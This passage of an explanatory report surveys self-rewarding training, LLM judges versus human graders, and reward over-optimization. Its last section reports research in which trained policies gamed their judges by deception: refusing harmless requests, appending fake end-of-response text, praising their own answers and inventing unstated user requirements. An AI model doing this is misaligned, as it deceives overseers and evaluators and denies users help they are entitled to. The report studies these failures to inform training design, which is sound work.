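3. **Score them.** The same model grades each response out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the results.
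4. **Form preference pairs.** The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. A program discards the pair if the scores are equal.
5. **Train.** The model trains on these pairs with DPO.
6. **Repeat.** The improved model writes and grades the next set of responses.

If the four replies to the dizzy patient had average scores of 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 1.3, the training pair would be the thorough reply and the advice to stop the tablets at once. The two middle replies would not be used.

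Yuan and colleagues ran three iterations. They trained the model only on the human-derived examples in the first and began using self-rewards in the second. "Baseline" in the table is a model trained only on the 3,200 answers.

| Measure | Baseline | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers: wins against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Answers: MT-Bench score out of 10 | 6.85 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
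| Judging: pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Judging: responses given 5 out of 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| Average length of answers | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The answers improved in both rounds of self-rewarding. On 256 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the second iteration's answers to the first's 55.5% of the time and the first's 11.7% of the time, with the rest ties. It preferred the third iteration to the second 47.7% of the time and the second to the third 12.5% of the time. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and more often preferred those from the later iterations.

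Self-rewarding improved the model's judging much less. Its two rounds raised pairwise accuracy by only 3.0 points in total, compared with 13.6 points from training on examples filtered by human rankings. The wording of the grading prompt affected accuracy more than either. The baseline's accuracy was 65.1% with a prompt that added up five separate points, but 26.6% with one that described five levels of quality.

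The answers also became more than twice as long. The model graded its own answers during training, and GPT-4 judged the result. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that both judges may favor long answers, in which case some of the measured gain reflects that preference. They also say they did not evaluate safety, and they leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their loop.

### Grading the grades

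Nothing in this loop trains the model to judge better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from Meta and Berkeley, adds a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two gradings of one response and decides which applied the criteria more accurately. If one grading gives full marks to a reply that omits warning signs and the other identifies the omission, the meta-judge should prefer the second.

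In each round, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response 11 times, for a total of 385,000 gradings. For each prompt, a program picked the response whose grades varied most, and the meta-judge compared that response's gradings in pairs, with each pair in both orders. A Bradley–Terry-type formula turned the wins into a rating for each grading. The highest- and lowest-rated gradings then formed a DPO pair for training the model to judge, alongside the usual pairs for training it to answer.

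The researchers also stopped answers from getting longer. They chose the shortest response with a score near the top, rather than always the highest-scoring one. A score was near enough if its distance from the top was within a set fraction of the score range. For example, if scores run from 2.8 to 4.8 and the fraction is 0.1, the chosen response is the shortest one scoring at least 4.6. For the rejected response, they used the longest one scoring near the bottom.

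The next table compares this method with self-rewarding training that uses the same length control but no meta-judge. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length. The model scored 22.9% before any of this training.

| Training | After grading examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding | 25.5% | 26.9% | 30.4% | 34.9% | 35.5% |
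| Meta-rewarding | 25.5% | 27.9% | 32.7% | 35.5% | 39.4% |

Answers stayed about the same length, so self-rewarding can produce gains that don't come from longer answers. The meta-judge's contribution is less clear. Its advantage was 0.6 points in the third round and about 4 in the fourth, although the judge received training only in the first two. With only one result per round, the larger gap in the fourth could be a delayed benefit or chance. The meta-judge is also the same model as the judge, so it may make the same mistakes and approve them.

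Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found another reason to doubt the judge. A model trained with DPO has an implied opinion of every response, which a program can calculate from its probabilities:

implied reward = β × log(probability now / probability under the reference model) + a constant for the prompt

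Here β controls how far training may move the model. If training doubled the probability of one reply and halved that of another, the model has in effect come to prefer the first. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the model's written grades matched this preference. Over three iterations with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the grades and the preference disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs, about the 50% expected by chance.

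As a remedy, they penalize disagreement during training and apply DPO only to pairs on which the two opinions match. They report a 14% improvement in the length-adjusted win rate. The two opinions could still agree and be wrong, since both could favor the longer response, so the method includes a separate correction for length.

### Why the loop struggles with mathematics

Self-rewarding training did little to improve the original model's mathematics. Its MT-Bench score for math, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17, and its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-rewarding. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their prompts contained too little reasoning. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) blame the grading instead. A single grade doesn't show where a long solution went wrong, and it's hard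 to define what a 3 out of 5 means for a proof.

In one method, the model judges individual steps of its own solutions. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The candidates with the most and fewest wins form a training pair, and the solution continues from the winner. The table shows the average accuracy of two Qwen math models on six sets of math problems. The first column shows accuracy after supervised training, and self-rewards begin in the second.

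| Model and method | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grading whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, comparing steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, grading whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, comparing steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

The larger model finished below its starting point when it graded whole solutions, but this is weak evidence that the original method makes models worse. The decline comes from two small sets of competition problems, where the final model solved one fewer problem out of 30 and two fewer out of 40. Its average on the other four sets rose slightly. There is stronger evidence that the method fails to produce steady improvement.

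At 72 billion parameters, the advantage of comparing steps also depends mostly on those two small sets. The smaller model's rise from 69.5% to 73.3% on MATH, a much larger set, is more convincing. But the method isn't purely self-taught, because its initial examples of judging came from OpenAI's o1 and a reward model trained on labeled reasoning steps.

### Using checkable tasks to train the critic

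A rule-based checker can bring outside information into the loop. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used one for Kimi K2, an open model from 2025 with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. On its Kimi site, the company describes K2 as its own critic for non-verifiable tasks, with verifiable tasks keeping the critic accurate. The process works as follows:

1. Before reinforcement learning, K2 learns to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data.
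2. K2 writes several responses to an open-ended prompt. In its role as critic, it compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. K2 also answers prompts whose results a program can check. Moonshot uses these responses and the checker's verdicts to update the critic.
4. The updated critic ranks the next responses to open-ended prompts.

Suppose K2 adds up the primes below 20 twice, getting 77 the first time and 78 the second because it counted 1 as a prime. The checker marks 77 as correct, and the critic can learn from this to prefer that response. Because the responses come from the current policy, the critic keeps learning about the policy's current mistakes, whereas a frozen reward model does not.

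The method depends on whether skill at catching wrong answers carries over to judging advice or prose. J1's results give some reason to doubt that it does. Training helped J1 far more on questions with correct answers than on human preferences, even though most of its training pairs came from ordinary chat. Kimi's announcement doesn't compare K2 with a version whose critic received no updates, so it doesn't show how much the updates help.

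The criteria in Moonshot's general rubrics are clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Two further rules forbid the policy from opening with praise for the user or explaining why its response is good. The second rule covers tricks such as writing "This advice follows current clinical guidelines", which adds nothing to the advice. Human annotators wrote additional rubrics for particular kinds of prompts, so people still set part of the grading standard.

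The company acknowledges that its rubrics may favor responses that sound confident, because they penalize disclaimers and hedging. A reply that tells the dizzy patient her symptoms are probably, but not certainly, harmless might lose to one that simply reassures her. Math problems are unlikely to correct this bias, because a correct answer is no better with a disclaimer.

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, from 2025, describes a method in which a frozen copy of the starting model grades research plans while the policy learns to write better ones. The grader has an advantage over the policy because it sees a rubric, which a language model extracted from a published paper with the same research goal.

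Human experts spent 225 hours assessing the machine-learning results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the starting model's for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the extracted rubrics. A jury of stronger models found relative improvements of 12% to 22% in tests that included medical research. These results are better evidence than a rise in the model's own grades, although a plan that experts prefer may still fail in practice. Freezing the grader prevents it from drifting along with the policy, but its weaknesses also stay fixed, and the policy can learn to exploit them.

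### Self-preference and shared errors

Language models tend to favor their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reported that models such as GPT-4 could distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people with better-than-chance accuracy. Models that had learned to recognize their own text more reliably also favored it more strongly.

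In self-rewarding training, part of a model's bias toward its own writing cancels out, because the model wrote all the responses it compares and an extra point for each doesn't change their ranking. The bias does harm when it is stronger for some responses than for others. For instance, the model may give more credit to the reply written in its most characteristic style, and training then makes that style more common. The bias can also distort the final evaluation, where a developer compares the trained model with others and uses the same model as the judge.

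A judge from another developer would avoid this direct form of self-preference, but it may still share the policy's errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, from 2025, reports that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble the judges' own, even after allowing for differences in ability. It also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

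Suppose a policy gives dangerous advice in 10% of its replies and a judge misses 10% of dangerous advice. If their errors are unrelated, the judge accepts dangerous advice in 1% of all replies. If both learned the same false belief about blood-pressure tablets and this belief causes all the dangerous replies, the judge could accept every one of them, which is 10% of all replies.

### When confidence is the only reward

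Some methods use no written verdict and instead reward the model when its answers match each other. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times, and every response with the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Suppose five of eight responses say that the primes below 20 add up to 78, and three give the correct sum, 77. The wrong responses get an advantage of +0.77 and the correct ones get −1.29, so the update makes the mistake more common.

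The policy could also earn the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question, and a developer who monitored only the reward would not see the problem. Every advantage would then be zero, so further training would not correct this.

Another option is to use the model's own probabilities as the reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, offer theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, and this is the kind of reward they analyze:

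reward of a response = log(probability that the current model gives it)

The model in this theory writes no critique and applies no criteria. A response earns more simply because the model was more likely to write it. Each round maximizes this reward while penalizing movement away from the current model. The exact solution to that problem raises every probability to a power and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

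new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + s)

The number s is positive, and it is larger when the penalty is weaker. Taking s = 1 and treating each answer as a whole response, the sum of primes develops like this:

| Answer | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 50% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 98.3% |
| 77 (correct) | 30% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 1.7% |
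| 75 (leaves out 2) | 20% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

The same process would have raised accuracy if 77 had been the most likely answer at the start. Rewarding confidence can therefore improve a model on questions where its most likely answer is already correct, but it makes the model worse on questions where that answer is wrong.

Fu and colleagues measure the starting model by a quantity they call the policy condition number:

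κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's most likely response)

κ₀ equals 2 if the top response always has a probability of 50%, but it can be enormous for long responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 90%, has an overall probability of about 0.003%, which gives a κ₀ of nearly 38,000. The paper's first theorem is that, in the hardest cases, a single round of training with n samples fails on at least roughly √(κ₀ × log|Π| / n) of prompts, where |Π| is the number of models that training could choose among. Training fails on a prompt if the trained model gives its own top response a probability of 50% or less.

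The second theorem covers T rounds. It limits the share of prompts on which the top response has a probability of at most 1 − δ, where δ is a margin that the reader can choose. Leaving out constants and logarithms, that share is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

In this formula, c is the lowest probability the model gives its top response for any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap between the log-probabilities of the top response and the runner-up. The theorem assumes that both stay above zero and that the ideal updated model is among those training can reach. The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, which Fu and colleagues present as the reason repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

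Neither theorem requires the top response to be correct, so the model whose confidence in 78 rose to 98.3% would count as a success. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference", but they also describe the result as improved performance and alignment, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

The case for repetition is also weaker than it looks, because any number of further rounds can at most halve the bound for a single round. Since c covers the starting model too, no top response starts with a probability below c. So κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, √κ₀ can't exceed 1/√c, and the term that shrinks is never larger than the one that stays.

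Yuan and colleagues' loop falls outside these theorems because its rewards come from written verdicts. When the model writes a verdict, it can give a low grade to a response it was very likely to write, for example when the grading prompt tells it to check for warning signs that its responses tend to leave out. The disagreement that Zhou and colleagues measured also suggests that a model's grades can differ considerably from its probabilities, although they compared changes in probability since the reference model, not the probabilities themselves. Written verdicts can therefore correct the policy in ways that its own confidence can't, but only where the model judges better than it writes.

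## How far have judges replaced human graders in commercial training?

Several developers of commercial models have written that language models supply some of their training rewards on non-verifiable tasks. They have published much less about how many rewards still come from people. In September 2026, OpenAI was still paying contractors to rate ChatGPT's responses, so judges had not completely replaced human graders.

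### What developers disclose about their own training

DeepSeek has been unusually specific about how it grades its models' outputs in training. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report (2024) describes using the model's own votes as feedback on open-ended questions, an approach taken from Constitutional AI. By DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the company had divided the grading by task type. Rule-based checkers graded reasoning tasks and agent tasks, the latter being those in which the model uses tools over many steps. A generative reward model graded general requests, using a separate rubric for each prompt.

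Alibaba's report on Qwen3 (2025) describes a different division of grading. If a task had a reference answer but good responses could vary in form, an earlier Qwen model compared the response with the reference. If there was no reference, Alibaba used a conventional reward model trained on human preferences, so grading its least verifiable tasks still depended on human choices. Moonshot relied less on people for such tasks by having Kimi K2 rank its own responses.

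American developers give fewer details. Google mentions "model-based generative rewards" in its report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) but doesn't say which tasks they cover. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), which describes the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic lists reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback but doesn't give the proportions.

OpenAI has explained one use of a judge in detail. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models to follow its safety policies. A judge that could read the relevant policy scored responses to safety-related prompts, and OpenAI used the scores as rewards. For GPT-5, OpenAI says that human trainers provided some of the data and that the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It also says that it scored responses for sycophancy (flattering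 users or agreeing with them too readily) and trained on those scores, but it doesn't say whether people or a model assigned them.

OpenAI reportedly relied increasingly on a more general grader, a "universal verifier" that rated responses automatically, even in creative writing. The claim appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, published shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025 and based on a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The article also links the verifier to the experimental OpenAI model that had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it doesn't explain how the verifier works or how often its ratings are right. This is some evidence that OpenAI was automating grades for subjective tasks, but not that one grader worked on all of them.

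### Judges for customers' models

OpenAI has said more about the judges its customers can use than about its own training. Its *Graders* documentation covers a service in which customers train an OpenAI model further on their own prompts. The customer supplies a grader that returns a number, usually from 0 to 1. The grader can be a string match, a measure of similarity to a reference text, a short Python program or a judge. OpenAI recommends a judge for open-ended answers that code can't assess.

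Customers can also combine graders with a formula. Suppose a clinic uses a program to check that any dose in a reply is safe and a judge to grade the advice. If the program gives a reply 0 for an unsafe dose and the judge gives it 0.9, averaging the scores produces a reward of 0.45. Multiplying them produces 0, so a high score from the judge can't make up for an unsafe dose.

The documentation still requires people before and after training. Beforehand, customers should collect answers of varying quality, have experts grade them and confirm that the judge ranks them in the same order. During or after training, they should compare the judge's scores with experts' scores. If the judge rates the policy highly and the experts don't, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge.

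In May 2025, OpenAI published a practical guide, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. Microsoft offers grader-based training for OpenAI's o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. OpenAI is now phasing out its own graders, along with the fine-tuning and evaluation services they support. This product decision doesn't show that OpenAI has stopped using judges to train its own models.

### How often judges agree with people

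Much of the early confidence in judges came from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics. On the first part, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons where neither chose a tie, and the experts agreed with each other in 81%. The figures fell to 66% and 63% when ties were included and GPT-4's verdict was treated as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the responses.

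A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other because individual choices are noisy. Suppose each expert independently picks the response that most experts prefer with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick it or both miss it:

agreement between experts = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 81% when q is about 89%. Now suppose the judge picks the majority's choice with probability j:

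agreement between judge and expert = jq + (1 − j)(1 − q)

An agreement of 85% implies that j is about 94%. Under these assumptions, GPT-4 matched the majority more often than a typical expert did. However, this calculation treats the experts' misses as random. A judge's misses may instead reflect a bias, such as a preference for long responses, and the agreement figure doesn't show whether they do.

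In a harder test, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on HealthBench, the medical conversations that Gunjal and colleagues used to test rubrics. GPT-4.1 and the physicians each judged whether responses met particular criteria, such as giving a clear referral in an emergency. Arora and colleagues measured agreement with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to the verdicts "met" and "not met". If 80% of the criteria are met, a judge that marks every criterion as met is right 80% of the time, but its macro F1 is only 0.44.

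GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 and did better than the average physician in five of the seven areas tested. This is encouraging for rubric-based rewards, but physicians had already decided what a good response should contain, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4.1 could have chosen those criteria itself.

The comparison was less favorable on longer professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a set of slides. Experts compared the models' work with that of professionals. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. OpenAI made the grader available to researchers but said it was not yet reliable enough to replace the experts. Newer judges may have closed the gap, but no judge can always agree with experts who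 disagree with each other this often.

### Training on AI feedback and on human feedback

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google tested what happens when a policy trains on a judge's choices, which agreement on fixed pairs doesn't show. They trained small versions of PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, with the same method and changed only whether people or a larger PaLM 2 model compared the responses. Human raters then assessed the trained policies.

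| Measure, as assessed by people | Before reinforcement learning | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to those of the starting model | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to favor either source, and people who compared the two policies' summaries side by side chose each about half the time. AI feedback did clearly better on harmlessness.

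Lee and colleagues also tried a design without a reward model. The judge rated each summary from 1 to 10 during training, and the summary's expected score was the reward. People preferred these summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, possibly because there was no reward model to become outdated.

The experiment is good evidence because people, not another judge, assessed the results. But readers can compare a short summary with the original post in a minute or two. They can't verify medical advice that quickly, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks on which human raters are often wrong.

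### What a judge saves

Language-model judges can save a developer a lot of human grading, even in a modest training run. If a run has 300 steps, and at each step the policy writes 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, the developer needs grades for 300 × 32 × 8 = 76,800 responses.

If a person takes six minutes to grade a response and earns $50 an hour, each grade costs $5. That wage is realistic for some of this work. Contractors reportedly earn over $50 an hour for rating ChatGPT's responses, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. The grading time is a guess and will vary with the task.

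OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, one of the judges in its grading service, at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. At those prices, a judge call with 2,000 tokens of input (the prompt, the response and the instructions) and 500 tokens of output would cost $0.008, half for input and half for output.

| Method | Cost of grading 76,800 responses |
|---|---|
| People, six minutes per response | $384,000 |
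| People, two minutes per response | $128,000 |
| Judge, one call per response | $614 |
| Judge, one call with 5,000 output tokens | $3,379 |
| Judge, 32 calls per response | $19,661 |

Under the original assumptions, human grading costs 625 times as much as the judge. A judge with prices ten times as high would still cost only $6,144, or 1.6% of the human total. The human total leaves out recruitment, training and the contracting firm's margin.

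The difference in time matters as much. At six minutes per response, human grading would take 7,680 hours, or 192 forty-hour weeks. Each step requires 256 grades before the policy can be updated. Even if 256 people graded one response each, grading would add at least 30 hours to the run, and all of them would have to be on call throughout.

Developers rarely paid people to grade this way, because they already used reward models. A judge mainly saves the cost of the comparisons a developer would otherwise buy to train the reward model and keep it up to date. If that took 50,000 comparisons at $5 each, they would cost $250,000, compared with $400 for a judge at the price above.

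The human work that remains can easily cost more than the judge. Having people regrade just 1% of the responses as an audit would cost $3,840, more than six times the cost of judging all of them once. Rubrics can cost far more. If every prompt in the run is new, the run needs 9,600 rubrics, which would cost $160,000 if experts paid $50 an hour took 20 minutes to write each one. Writing a rubric by hand saves time on a single run only if it takes less than the 48 minutes a person would need to grade all eight responses to the prompt. However, the developer can reuse the rubric in later runs, whereas people would have to grade every new response. These figures also exclude the cost incurred if the policy learns to get high scores from the judge for poor responses.

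### The work that people still do

People still rate responses directly. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, uses leaked documents to describe how OpenAI employs hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarizes what the user wants, and rates and critiques a set of responses. Ratings run from one to seven, according to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

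Under Project Lily's instructions, contractors look for qualities that are hard to define, including sycophancy, patronizing language and claims to human experience, such as a reply that begins "as a chef". According to Tom's Hardware, they flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise check accuracy. One reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. A language-model judge given those guidelines would have the same problem, but the developer could at least use it to regrade old responses under each new version for a few dollars.

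Ratings like these could train a reward model, or teach or test a judge.

Google uses human raters on a larger scale. A Guardian investigation from September 2025, reproduced in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, found thousands of people rating and moderating the output of Gemini and other Google products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker described a limit of 10 minutes per task. Google told the Guardian that such ratings help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. If so, these workers mostly evaluate trained models rather than supply the rewards used in training.

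Other contractors write the standards that judges apply. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) describes contractors at Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI developers, who write rubrics for teaching models and evaluating their responses. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor's contractors also help create the tasks and rubrics for its own benchmark of medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. A doctor in this job might write the criterion "lists warning signs that need urgent care" once, and a judge could then check thousands of replies to the dizzy patient against it.

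DeepSeek has used a generative reward model for general requests, but human testers still have a role there. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company thanks several of them for feedback on the models' capabilities.

Some of this work is checking other people's work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who wrote math problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. When a model's solution went wrong, he marked the first bad step and corrected it. Other mathematicians had to approve each problem, and about half of his own assignments were reviews, which paid $25 an hour instead of the advertised $50. A rule-based checker could mark the final answers to these problems, but developers still paid people to find errors in the reasoning.

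### When human graders use AI

Developers also have to make sure that human feedback comes from humans. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three admitted to using it. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts ban the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

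Reviewers on OpenAI's projects check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording or very fast completion. Their instructions forbid them to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation, or to tell contractors what made them suspicious. They also may not use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable, so much of the enforcement depends on the reviewers' own impressions of the writing.

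These accounts don't show how common the practice is on OpenAI's projects. An older experiment suggests it can be widespread when the task is easy to automate. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers they hired to summarize text had used a language model. Workers who choose between two responses write less, so they may have less reason to cheat, but cheating is also harder to detect because there is less text to check.

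Human graders who secretly use AI can make a judge look more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with human labels 70% of the time and with labels from another language model 95% of the time. If a fifth of the supposedly human labels come from that model, the measured agreement will be 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%, five points higher than the judge's actual agreement with people. Checking the judge against these labels would also tend to miss errors that the two models share.

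Genuine human labels can also be poor. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst. A few such graders do limited damage. If honest graders pick the better response 80% of the time and 5% of graders reverse their choices, the overall figure falls to 77%.

### Removed or moved?

Judges have removed some human work. DeepSeek doesn't need a person to compare responses to every general request, and neither does a customer who trains a model with OpenAI's graders. But much of the human work has moved to writing rubrics, providing reference answers and checking judges. Some contractors still rate responses much as InstructGPT's contractors did in 2022.

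circe argues that this work will disappear as well, because models learn to do whatever the labels teach them and can then produce the data more cheaply. The results of Gunjal and colleagues with model-written rubrics lend this some support. The argument is weaker for audits. A developer who replaces the experts in an audit with a second judge learns whether two models agree, and still needs people to find out whether both are wrong.

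The companies don't publish how many hours of human grading they buy, so outsiders can't tell whether the total has fallen. Total hours could have risen even if hours per response fell, because developers now train on many more responses and in more specialized fields. The available evidence indicates that people grade a much smaller share of the responses used in training but still set and check much of the standard that models use to grade the rest.

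## How do models learn to fool their judges?

The reward rises during training if the policy improves, but it also rises if the policy learns what its judge overlooks. Researchers tell the two apart with a second judge. The training judge supplies the rewards, while the reference judge, usually a stronger one, scores the same responses without influencing the policy. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the reference judge's scores fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge.

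### Two scores that come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people, to avoid collecting human preferences throughout training. The gold model labeled comparisons, a second reward model learned from these labels, and the policy trained against the second model. The policy's gold score rose at first and then declined. Later experiments adopted this design.

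*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the formula that fits this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over responses from the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become. The constant α sets how fast the gold score improves early on, and β sets how quickly errors in the second reward model reduce that improvement.

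With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, for example, the gold score peaks at 2.2 when d is 7.4. It drops to 1.9 when d is 12 and returns to zero, its starting value, when d is 20.1. The constants vary between experiments, but the score in this formula always returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, so training a policy well past the peak can erase everything it gained.

Gao and colleagues found that both constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which lets a developer predict the gold score that a policy will reach. Larger policies had higher gold scores overall, but the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was about the same, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. A penalty on KL divergence, which OpenAI had used with InstructGPT to limit over-optimization, did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance.

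Over-optimization also happens without a separate reward model. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall in policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score. It also tested a correction for response length, which didn't stop the over-optimization and may have made it worse. These findings matter for self-rewarding loops because they usually train with DPO, and some rely on a length correction.

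Gao and colleagues also varied the number of preference comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they didn't identify a law for its effect. So a developer can't use their results to work out how many more comparisons it would take to train safely for twice as long.

A reference judge in a real project can be wrong, unlike the gold model in these experiments, whose scores define what counts as good.

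### Judges that reason and policies that deceive them

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to language-model judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. This team, from Meta and Yale, is not the one that built DeepSeek-GRM. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which graded responses from 0 to 9.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these grades. Some judges gave a grade without reasoning first. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's chain of thought, then had GRPO training that gave higher rewards for grades closer to the reference judge's. Each judge then provided the rewards for training three small policies for up to 1,200 steps. The reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

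The policies hacked non-reasoning judges of every size. Most eventually earned close to 9 out of 9 from the training judge while their scores from the reference judge collapsed. With a larger training judge, the reference scores peaked higher and collapsed later. Liu and colleagues tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none prevented the collapse, in line with the earlier result for reward models.

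The policies trained on reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to do much better. Their reference scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. But when the researchers inspected 100 examples from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it got its high scores by deception. It consistently refused harmless requests, added text that imitated the end of the response, and praised its own answer.

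The judge's instructions already told it to look for attempts to manipulate the grade and to treat them as very poor work. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The strategy also fooled a judge not used in training. In the version of Arena-Hard the researchers used, GPT-4.1 compares each model's responses with a baseline model's. The table gives win rates with an adjustment meant to discount the effect of style.

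| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 8B, trained on a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 8B, trained on a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |

The policy trained on a pairwise judge had learned another way to deceive, by inventing requirements that the user never stated and that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as real and mark down the other response for missing them. Without the adjustment for style, this policy won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons.

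Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so training on a reasoning judge doesn't always teach deception that carries over this well. But a customer choosing a model by its Arena-Hard score would have had no reason to suspect the Llama policies.

### Why agreement tests gave no warning

Before training the policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge's grades agreed with the reference judge's on a fixed set of ordinary responses. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

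| Training judge | Agreement | Reference scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the reference judge | 89.3 | High |

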